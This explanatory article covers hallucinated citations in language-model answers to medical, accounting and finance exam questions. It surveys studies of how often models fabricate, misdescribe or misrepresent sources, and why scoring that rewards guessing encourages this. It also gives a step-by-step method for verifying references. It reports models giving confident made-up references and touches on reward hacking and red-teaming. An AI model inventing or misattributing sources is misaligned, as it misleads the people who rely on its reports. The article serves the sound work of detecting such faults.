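# Hallucinated and unverifiable citations in AI answers to professional exam questions, and how to check them

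## What a citation in an exam answer claims, and how it can be wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pass many of the written exams for doctors, accountants and financial analysts. When they explain an answer, they often name a source for it, such as a textbook, clinical guideline, research paper or regulation. Any such statement counts as a citation, from a full reference to "according to the guideline". Some of these sources do not exist. Others exist but are cited with the wrong title or year, or do not say what the model attributes to them. Citations with any of these faults are called hallucinated citations. They also occur outside exams. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, mention attorneys whom judges fined over such citations in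 legal briefs, and a journal article in which 19 of the 29 references were to sources that do not exist. These faults are easier to miss in an exam, because the marking scheme covers the answer but not the source.

### One answer, four claims

Take an invented example. A question asks how soon to operate on a 78-year-old with a broken hip who is otherwise well, and the model replies:

> B. Within 48 hours. Early surgery lowers the risk of complications and of death (Harlow and Meade, *Orthopaedic Trauma*, 4th edition, p. 612).

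The book, its authors and the patient are all invented. A reader who trusts the bracketed citation accepts four things. First, the book exists. Second, the details are right, so anyone who opens the fourth edition at the pinpoint (the exact place cited, here page 612) finds the right passage. Third, that passage supports the model's reason, meaning that its text is enough to establish that reason. Fourth, the model got its reason from that passage.

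Each kind of faulty citation gets one of these claims wrong. A citation is fabricated if the book does not exist, or if the book is real but the cited page or other numbered part does not exist. For example, a citation to page 612 of the fourth edition is fabricated if that edition ends at page 580. A citation is misdescribed if it names a real source but gets a detail wrong, such as listing Meade as an author when Meade is not one, or giving page 612 when the passage is on page 621. A patient reader can usually still find the passage.

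A misrepresented citation names a real source that does not support the answer's claim. An answer might cite page 612 for a claim about deaths after early surgery, when the page reports only that patients go home sooner. This fault takes longer to catch than the others because the title, edition and page number are all correct, so somebody has to read the page.

Other citations are unverifiable, meaning the checker can neither confirm nor refute them. "Standard orthopaedic texts recommend early surgery" doesn't name a source to look up. A full reference to an out-of-print manual may also be unverifiable if the checker can't get a copy. Whether a citation counts as unverifiable therefore depends on the checker as well as the model, since a colleague with a better library might be able to check it.

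The fourth claim is that the model drew on the page it cites. No kind of fault is named after this claim, because a page can fully support the model's reason even if the model didn't draw on it.

### How studies divide the same faults

Researchers draw these lines in different places, so rates from different studies rarely measure the same thing. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) give a detailed set of codes in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. Their study was a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system fail. For the part on false statements, they gave 15 models 131 medical prompts and had other language models, called model judges, grade the replies. They instructed one judge, which handled only citations, to list every outside source in a reply, including guideline numbers, named trials and laws, look each one up with a search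 tool, and assign it a code.

| Claim that fails | Kind of citation | Codes of Pan and colleagues, with their examples | Term of Resnik and Hosseini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Fabricated | 2A, fabricated: an article in "J Imaginary Med" | Hallucinated |
| The details are right | Misdescribed | 2E, memory or retrieval error: a wrong title, year, page or DOI (a paper's permanent online identifier) | Bibliometrically incorrect |
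| The source supports the reason | Misrepresented | 2B, misrepresented: a trial found no benefit and the model reports a big one. 2C, irrelevant: a vitamin C paper behind a claim about bipolar disorder | Contextually inaccurate |
| None, the checker cannot tell | Unverifiable | 2D, vague or incomplete: "PubMed review" with no specifics | None |
| The model drew on the source | No name | None | None |

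Some citation problems don't fit the codes neatly. Code 2B covers a claim that contradicts its source, and 2C covers a source on another subject. Neither covers the common case of a source that is on the right subject but doesn't say enough to support the model's claim. The imaginary page 612 is an example, and two careful graders could code it differently. A page number beyond the end of a real book would probably be coded 2E, a wrong detail, although the cited page does not exist. No code covers a precise reference to a source that nobody can obtain, so the judge could only return 0.5, its mark for "uncertain".

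A sixth code, 2F, covers wrong external identifiers. Its examples are a misdescribed billing code and a fake crisis-line number, neither of which is a citation in the ordinary sense. A wrong DOI goes under 2E, and the step in the instructions where the judge assigns codes lists only 2A to 2E. Anyone comparing counts across studies should probably leave 2F out.

Pan and colleagues report citation errors in 20% of cases for reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before they answer) and 15.4% for the rest. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for an ordinary exam, because the prompts came from a collection that had already led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into errors, and a physician then kept the clearest cases. The grading was also imperfect, as the full set of judges classified only 81.9% of 260 test cases correctly. The paper is inconsistent about the overall hallucination rate. The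 abstract gives a figure above 74%, while the text gives 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones, an average of about 67% across all fifteen.

Resnik and Hosseini use the word "hallucinated" only for citations of things that do not exist. They cite a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 176 citations on mental health. About 56% contained errors, but only one in five was hallucinated in this narrow sense. The reported hallucination rate for the same output could therefore be 56% or 20%, depending on the definition.

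They also cite a meta-analysis of medical publications as a human baseline. In those publications, almost 17% of quotations (statements that an author attributes to a source) are inaccurate, and roughly half of those errors are major. A model that misrepresents one source in ten therefore has a real problem, but that rate doesn't show that it is worse than the medical literature.

### What the answer key leaves out

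Several kinds of exam come up in this field:

- In-training exams are yearly tests for doctors who are learning a speciality. They track progress and license nobody; researchers have tried GPT-5 on the orthopaedic one.
- Board exams certify a doctor as a specialist once training is over.
- The CFA exams, three levels run by the CFA Institute, lead to a widely held qualification for investment analysts and test a code of conduct as well as finance.
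- Accountancy entry exams, such as the CPA exam in the United States, stand between a candidate and the profession, and draw on accounting standards, auditing rules and tax law.

Many professional exam questions are multiple choice and marked only on the letter chosen. A model that correctly answers B gets the mark whether the page it cites supports its reasoning, contradicts it, or doesn't exist. It would get the same mark without a citation. Human candidates don't normally cite sources in their answers, so exam boards have had little reason to mark them.

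Scores on benchmarks built from exam questions also don't measure whether citations are correct. MedQA, a large set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is the usual benchmark for medical models, and the median score in the tests by Pan and colleagues was 86%. Such a score can even do some harm, because a reader who learns that answer B was correct has a reason, though a poor one, to trust the citation that came with it.

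### How a model writes a reference from memory

A memory-only answer is one that the model produces without search or supplied documents. With retrieval, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model before or while it answers. A model answering from memory has no catalogue to consult. Training has adjusted its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to text that tends to follow the text before it, and it writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one word or piece of a word at a time. The model has seen the form of a reference very many times, so after "4th edition, p." it is nearly certain to write a number of up to four digits, but the form doesn't determine which number is correct.

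Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a hallucinated citation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon University, 2001. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but a year that was off by one. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three got the field right but not the title, which few documents contain.

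The paper has a mathematical account of why this should happen. It starts from a simpler task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more probability than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

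Here err is the rate at which the model generates false statements, err_iiv is its error rate when classifying statements as true or false (on an even mix of true statements and random false ones), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far its probabilities are off, on average, at that one cut-off. Both subtracted terms are usually small. For example, each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and ordinary pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true from false statements in some area will generate false ones there, even if its training text contained no errors.

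Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no rules that a model can learn. For such facts, the paper derives a more specific lower bound on the error rate, which is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the number of facts that appear once in a sample is a good guide to how many don't appear at all.

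Kalai and colleagues have no data on page or article numbers, so extending their result from birthdays to pinpoints is an inference, but it seems fairly safe. Thousands of documents mention a major guideline by name, and many of them give its year, but far fewer give the number of a particular recommendation. The page number of a given sentence in the fourth edition of a textbook may appear in one document or none, and it will change in the fifth edition. A model can also partly guess an author or a journal from the subject, but not a page number. Errors are therefore probably more common towards the end of a reference, with famous sources being real but having wrong pinpoints, and obscure ones more often being invented entirely.

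The theorem applies to the model after pretraining. Developers then post-train it by rewarding good answers, partly to remove errors like these. The second half of the paper is about why so many of these errors remain.

### The grading argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at mark each answer right or wrong, and only the tenth gives any credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p from answering and 0 from abstaining. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is, and even a blind guess among four options earns an average of a quarter of a point.

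Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. The expected score from answering is now

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score comes to 4p − 3. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 of a point on average by answering. At 60% it loses 0.6, and a blind guess among four options loses 2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 beside t = 0.75. That is a slip, as a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two thirds.)

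Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the other 52%. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, it scores −201 over 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56. Both would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores 0, although neither was answering under that rule.

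The main objection is that the rule creates an incentive but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about an equivalent rule, does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident in a made-up page number will answer at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

There is also evidence that stating the scoring rule has little effect on how models answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 then-leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and MedQA. At 100 points, it makes sense to answer only when about 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score −910.

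Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that abstention in small open models depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports a 2026 test by Kalai's group in which four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four still scored below a policy of never answering.

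This counts against the remedy more than against the diagnosis. When Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training instead of the prompt, wrong answers on competition mathematics fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose to about 34%. We would expect this if rewards shape guessing. The result also suggests that rewriting benchmarks will help only to the extent that developers train towards them. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

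*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists grading alongside two other explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program which looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would not be a viable product. The other explanation is training on human preferences, which may be more important for citations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Grading against an answer key ignores the source, but a rater who is impressed by "p. 612" and does not check the book rewards the model for including it.

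In principle, the penalty could apply directly to citations, with a model giving a page number only when it is more than 75% sure of it. The right threshold would depend on how much harm an error could do. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes of a lecture by Kalai, points out that a wrong birthday is usually harmless, but harmful when a hospital needs it to verify a patient's treatment. Similarly, a wrong page number matters less than an invented recommendation on a drug dose. Caution can also make a citation harder to check. A model that replaces "p. 612" with "the chapter on hip fractures" avoids a likely error but leaves the checker forty pages to read, and if it cites only "standard texts", nobody can check the citation at all.

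## Asking a model for its sources

How often a model invents a source depends partly on how somebody asks for one. A tester therefore has several choices to make before checking any reference: whether to require a source or wait for the model to offer one, how many to ask for and in what format, whether to turn web search on, whether to accept "I cannot give a source", and how many times to ask each question. For the broken-hip question, one reasonable request would be:

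> Answer the question and give your reason. Then name one source that supports the reason, with authors, title, edition or year, and page or recommendation number. If you cannot name a source that you are confident exists, write "no source".

### One missing reference, 26 models

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. Each model had to give a title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or the paper's ID number in PubMed, a large index of medical papers, all from memory. The researchers ran two versions of the prompt repeatedly and sorted the 24,518 usable responses into four classes.

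| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in four bibliographic indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference can still contain errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of verifiable references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. About half of the verifiable references were therefore misdescribed citations, and only 14.9% of all responses were right in every field. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found real papers about equally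 often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses were verifiable). But Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the study, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%. The overall rate of 55.4% depends on the mix of old, new, large and small models, so it is not a reliable estimate for any single model.

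Exam questions are probably easier to source than these passages, because they mostly rest on textbook knowledge, while the passages come from research papers. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there was no original for a model to reproduce, although any real paper would have counted. The test was also lenient because the researchers didn't check whether a real paper supported the passage, so a misrepresented citation could count as fully correct.

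### Leaving room for a refusal

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it also declined 52.1% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decline 521 and supply 479 references, of which 102 would be fabricated. The chance that a request ends in an invented paper is therefore 10.2% (102 of 1,000). For somebody who already has a reference from the model, the chance that it is fabricated is 21.3% (102 of 479).

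Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of its responses, which is slightly worse than Opus 4.8 by the first measure and much better by the second. The choice between them depends on how much harm a fabricated paper does. The grading rule of Kalai and colleagues can account for this harm if a real paper counts as a right answer and a fabricated one as an error. Out of 1,000 requests, Opus 4.8 names 377 real papers and Sonnet 4.5 at least 840. Opus 4.8 then scores higher only if the penalty for a fabricated paper is more than about 17 times the credit for a real one.

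Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of requests, while the other 24 models each declined fewer than 3%. Some of them might have declined more often if the prompt had offered declining as an option. Moon's abstention tests suggest that such wording matters a lot. A tester can also check whether a model uses the option sensibly by including a few questions that have no correct source. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of how later training affects citations, uses such questions because any source a model gives for them must be fabricated.

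Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model failed to answer correctly and finds the share on which it guessed instead of declining. The firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

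A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the test, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% wrong, and so guessed on roughly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so September's figures are not directly comparable with later ones. The test consists of factual questions, not requests for references. Its results give some idea of how likely a model is to write "no source", but not of how many sources it will invent.

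### How hard to press

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write a total of 36 academic-style documents under different citation requirements, then looked up the references automatically. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often than they fabricated citations. Dropping the demand for a source may therefore reduce bad references but increase unsupported claims, and a tester who counts only bad references would miss that increase. Because the sample is small, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

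Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, argues that requests for citations cause models to hallucinate them. Ten models produced no citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. But those prompts told the models not to cite papers, so the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction, not what a model does with an exam question that never mentions sources. To find that out, a tester has to ask the question without mentioning sources in one run, count the sources the model gives, and require a source in a separate run.

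The effect of the number of references is less clear. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four models on 144 research questions, asking for either five references or a longer literature survey with eight. With the survey prompt, the share of references matched to a real paper rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet and fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5-14B, a small open model. The survey prompt also changed the writing task, so the difference can't be attributed to the number alone. Setting a minimum is still risky. Naser's prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed and also to list at least eight, but a model that can recall only five such papers can't follow both instructions. One source for each claim is usually enough for an exam answer.

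Restricting the publication date reduced accuracy much more. When Zhao and colleagues asked for papers from a recent period, typically the last five years, Claude Sonnet's share of matched references fell from 38.1% to 11.9% and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. Almost all the references were dated within the requested period, so they appeared to meet the request. Naser found the same pattern in all ten models, with 74.1% of references failing the check when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for foundational work. Recent papers have had less time to be discussed in models' training data. Asking for "the latest guideline" or "the current edition" probably carries a similar risk.

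In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for exactly ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. They turned search off and told the models not to fabricate. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They found errors in 55.0% of the references, and 28.3% cited papers that do not exist. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The models thus fabricated many references despite the instruction, but without a comparison run, we can't tell how many fabrications it prevented.

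The fabrication rate also seemed to depend on the topic. The models fabricated 6.7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which several large trials cover, and 50% on combined monitoring of the injured brain, where large trials are lacking. Each figure is based on only 30 references, and the researchers linked the difference to the availability of large trials after seeing the results.

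### Which format to ask for

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Five specified an ordinary written style, one only a PubMed number, and one only a DOI. The researchers searched PubMed for each cited paper. When they found it, Med-V1, a small model they had trained as a judge, compared the claim with the paper's title and abstract.

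| Format requested | Citations matched to a PubMed entry | Matched citations that did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver (medical styles) | 61.4% to 83.3% | 42.8% to 55.8% across all five written styles |
| APA or MLA (general academic styles) | 44.6% to 50.4% | As above |
| PubMed number only | 100% | GPT-4o 96.3%, GPT-5 85.7% |
| DOI only | A minority | GPT-4o over 80%, GPT-5 47.5% |

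Checking only that a PubMed number exists can be misleading. PubMed numbers its entries in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. A tester who checked only for existence would have passed every PubMed number, including one that GPT-5 gave to support a claim about skin moisturizers but that belonged to a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery.

The differences between written styles are harder to interpret. A citation counted as fabricated if the search tool couldn't match it to PubMed, so a style the tool could match more easily could score better for that reason alone. A real textbook outside PubMed would also have counted as fabricated. The judge matched human labels about 75% of the time on this set of questions, and it could not detect support that appeared only in a paper's full text. The gap between bare PubMed numbers and written references is probably too large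 for these problems to explain.

It makes sense to ask for a written reference and an identifier together, because the two can contradict each other. One model in the study by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a paper on heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Neither the title nor the number alone would have revealed the mismatch. The model should be free to omit the identifier, since a missing identifier is also a weak sign that the reference is fabricated. In the neurocritical care test, 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with 20% of those with one.

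The requested citation format can also affect how many claims there are to check. In the study by Jin and colleagues, human experts averaged 10.3 cited claims per answer. GPT-5 averaged 36.3 when asked for Vancouver style, but the cited papers supported only 8.3 of them.

### Search on or off

Testing a model from memory alone shows what it has retained, while testing it with search shows what a user of the whole product would get. Both tests are legitimate, but a result that mixes them is hard to interpret.

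*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools as ordinary users would use them. Thirteen health librarians asked for articles on two subjects, a way of teaching patients before discharge and special diets for patients with few white blood cells, and then asked for more. OpenEvidence, a medical tool reported to draw on collections of medical literature, gave no hallucinated citations. The rate was 3.0% for the search-based tool Perplexity, 27% for Claude, 42% for Copilot, 63% for Gemini and 70% for ChatGPT.

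After the librarians removed repeats, ChatGPT's rate rose to 81% and Copilot's to 73%, because the tools often repeated real articles but rarely repeated invented ones. Both ways of counting are defensible, but researchers have to state which one they use.

Simple PubMed searches on the same subjects returned 134 articles, all of them real, but only 41 were relevant. Perplexity found 42 relevant articles, but this took 44 prompts, compared with two PubMed searches. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the librarians collected the data in August and September 2024, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge the current tools.

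There seems to be no published test of how often models released since September 2026 invent papers, textbooks or guidelines, but there is one for legislation. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court cases and checked whether each section of law they cited existed. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Carbon invented three of 3,995. Weak models invented a far larger share, up to 53.0%.

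The best current models can evidently cite some kinds of source from memory with almost no fabrications, but the same may not be true of page numbers in textbooks. Many documents quote statutes by section, and a long code numbers its sections in sequence, so even a wrong guess often matches a section that exists. A section that exists may still be the wrong one. The researchers compared the cited sections with those the court relied on, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and most of the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when citing from memory.

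In the same study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave every model a tool for searching the law. The commercial models then invented almost no sections, but four small models never used the tool. One of them, Qwen3-8B, still invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. A tester should therefore record whether the model searched as well as whether search was on.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

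| Study | What the models had to do | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing reference from memory | No such title in four indexes | 55.4% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | List ten recent papers from memory | Any error; no such paper | 55.0%; 28.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Answer a medical question in a written citation style | Not matched in PubMed; matched but unsupported | 17% to 55%; 43% to 56% |
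| Ettien and colleagues | Find articles, using 2024 tools as they came | No matching source found | 0% to 70%, repeats included |
| Davis and Mahmoud | Write an academic-style document | Invalid or inconsistent reference | Higher under stricter demands |

The nearly identical figures of 55.4% and 55.0% measure different things. Topaz and colleagues counted only papers that don't exist, while Seifi and Seyfi counted any error, even a mistyped page number. If Topaz and colleagues had counted every reference with an error in any field, their rate would have been up to 85% of the references supplied. The librarians counted a reference as real even if its year or volume was wrong.

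The rate also depends on how strictly a study matches references to database records. When Naser accepted slightly looser matches, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 28.9% to 14.0%. Some studies also leave many references undecided. Zhao and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject between 36% and 61% of references, depending on the model and prompt. They checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and only four were real.

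GPT-4o's results varied widely with these choices. Working from memory, it gave a verifiable reference in 47.1% of responses in the study by Topaz and colleagues. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, it gave a reference that matched a real paper 23.5% of the time, and 1.9% of the time with a date restriction. Comparing two models therefore requires giving both the same questions under the same conditions.

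### Repeat runs and what to record

The same prompt can produce a real source on one run and an invented one on the next. If a model invents a source for a certain question one time in five, the chance of seeing it happen at least once is 20% with one run, 49% with three, and 89% with ten. Seifi and Seyfi ran each prompt once. Grok-4 made no errors on one topic and had errors in all ten references on two others, but a single run can't show whether the difference was due to the topic or to chance.

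Three runs per question seems a sensible minimum. Naser also ran each prompt three times and found that references that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those in two or more. A tester short of time should therefore check the one-off references first, although about one in nine of the recurring ones also failed to match a real paper. Running a 100-question exam three times still tests the model on only 100 questions.

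For each run, the tester should record:

- **The exact model version and settings.** Of the seven librarians who used ChatGPT in the comparison by Ettien and colleagues, only three reported which model they had. Settings include the reasoning effort and, where the tester can control it, the temperature, which determines how much chance enters the choice of each word.
- **The date.** Companies update the models behind their websites, and an old result may describe a system that nobody can use any more.
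- **The full prompt.** This includes any instruction on the number, age or format of sources, and whether the model could decline. A chat website may add hidden instructions of its own, so the tester should also note whether the model ran there or through a programming interface.
- **The search setting.** The record should show whether search was available, whether the model used it, and which documents it opened.
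- **The complete output.** Refusals and failed responses belong in the record too. Topaz and colleagues excluded 359 empty or fragmentary responses and reported the number, so a reader can see that these exclusions could hardly have changed the overall rate.

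## Checking whether a cited paper exists

With the model's references on record, the tester can start to look them up. Research papers are the easiest sources to check because public indexes list most of them. (Many textbooks and guidelines are missing from those indexes and need other methods.) The lookup runs in this order:

1. Split the reference into fields: title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and identifier.
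2. Resolve the DOI or PubMed number, which means opening the record it leads to.
3. Compare the title in that record with the cited title.
4. Search for the cited title in several indexes.
5. Score how similar the cited title is to the closest title found.
6. Compare the authors, year and journal.
7. Give a verdict.

Splitting a citation into fields is easy with an exam answer, because the tester can ask the model to put each field on its own line, but much harder when the references come from a PDF. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in AI survey papers that had failed an automatic check. Only 5.1% of these references were pure inventions, while 78.5% referred to real papers but had been garbled by the PDF extraction.

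### Why a working identifier is not enough

Like a bare PubMed number, a DOI that resolves shows only that some paper has it, and a model can attach it to a reference for a paper that doesn't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, includes a reference that lists five authors, the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", and an ID from the preprint archive arXiv. The ID works, but it opens a paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicks the link and sees a genuine paper may well not check whether those details match.

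*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 references, some correct and the rest with one of 14 kinds of fault. Checking only whether the DOI resolved caught 21.8% of the faulty references in the main public part of the benchmark. The researchers chose the mix of faults, so the figure would differ for other sets of references. Many references can't be checked this way, as only 46% of the correct ones had a DOI.

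A dead identifier doesn't prove much either. The model may have got one digit wrong in a real paper's PubMed number, or the PDF extraction may have cut a valid DOI short. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the literature on magnetism, therefore checks separately whether the identifier resolves and whether the paper exists. An audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, also led by Topaz, made the same distinction. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, it counted a reference missing from every database as fabricated, and a real one with the wrong identifier as a reference error. About one in eleven of the automated system's flags was wrong (91% precision).

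### Searching for the title

The tester should search for the title in more than one index, because each has gaps. Crossref, a registry of DOIs, covers older work poorly, so *MagTrace* then searches OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. In the 26-model study by Topaz and colleagues, OpenAlex found 548 real works outside the biomedical literature that a medical index could easily have missed.

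An ordinary web search covers more sources, but a page that repeats a citation is not evidence that the paper exists. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a citation to a nonexistent survey paper on deploying language models. The citation appeared on web pages, but no index had a record of the paper, and the preprint ID led to a study comparing two kinds of search. An existing checker accepted the citation because a web page repeated its title and authors.

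The tester should also check that an empty result came from a completed search. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the model judge's web lookups got worse during data collection, and the judge began failing to confirm real works, which pushed its verdicts towards "fabricated". The tester should therefore log timeouts and errors separately from searches that ran and found nothing.

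### Scoring the match

The cited title will rarely match the index letter for letter, so most checkers use a similarity score. A common one is

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both strings. The score is 1 for identical strings and 0 for strings with nothing in common. Python's *difflib*, the standard tool for calculating it, finds M by taking the longest run of characters that both strings share, then doing the same with whatever is left on each side of that run.

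Suppose a model cites "Hip fracture in women" and the closest title in the index is "Hip fracture in men" (both titles are made up for this example). In lower case, the longest run they share is "hip fracture in" plus the space after it, which is 16 characters. The remaining "women" and "men" share 3 more, so M is 19. The titles have 21 and 19 characters, so T is 40, and the score is 2 × 19/40, or 0.95.

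| Cited title | Closest title in the index | M | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture in women | Hip fracture in men | 19 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Hip fractures among men | Hip fracture in men | 18 | 42 | 0.86 |
| Hip fracture in men | Hip fracture in men: a cohort study | 19 | 53 | 0.72 |

(The last row leaves out the colon, as most checkers remove punctuation first.)

A threshold of 0.90 gets all three wrong, accepting a paper about the other sex and rejecting two references that a reader would recognize at once. Any otherwise exact title that is cut short, for example by dropping the subtitle, scores below 0.90 if it loses more than about 18% of its characters.

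Topaz and colleagues used this formula with a threshold of 0.90 and then reviewed every match by hand. The review removes different papers with similar titles, but it can't recover a real paper that scored below the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that a heavily reworded title could have been classed as "fabricated". Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 and found that some of their unmatched references were close paraphrases of real titles. Deciding whether such a reference is fabricated or only misdescribed takes judgement, whatever the threshold.

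It is better to have two thresholds and check by hand whatever falls between them. *MagTrace* similarly left out 41 of its 589 citations because the nearest title was too similar to rule out a match but not similar enough to confirm one. Python's rule of thumb is that a score above 0.6 means a close match, so a tester could reasonably inspect everything between 0.6 and an exact match. For references from PDFs, even 0.6 may be too high, because the garbled references to real papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* averaged only 37% similarity.

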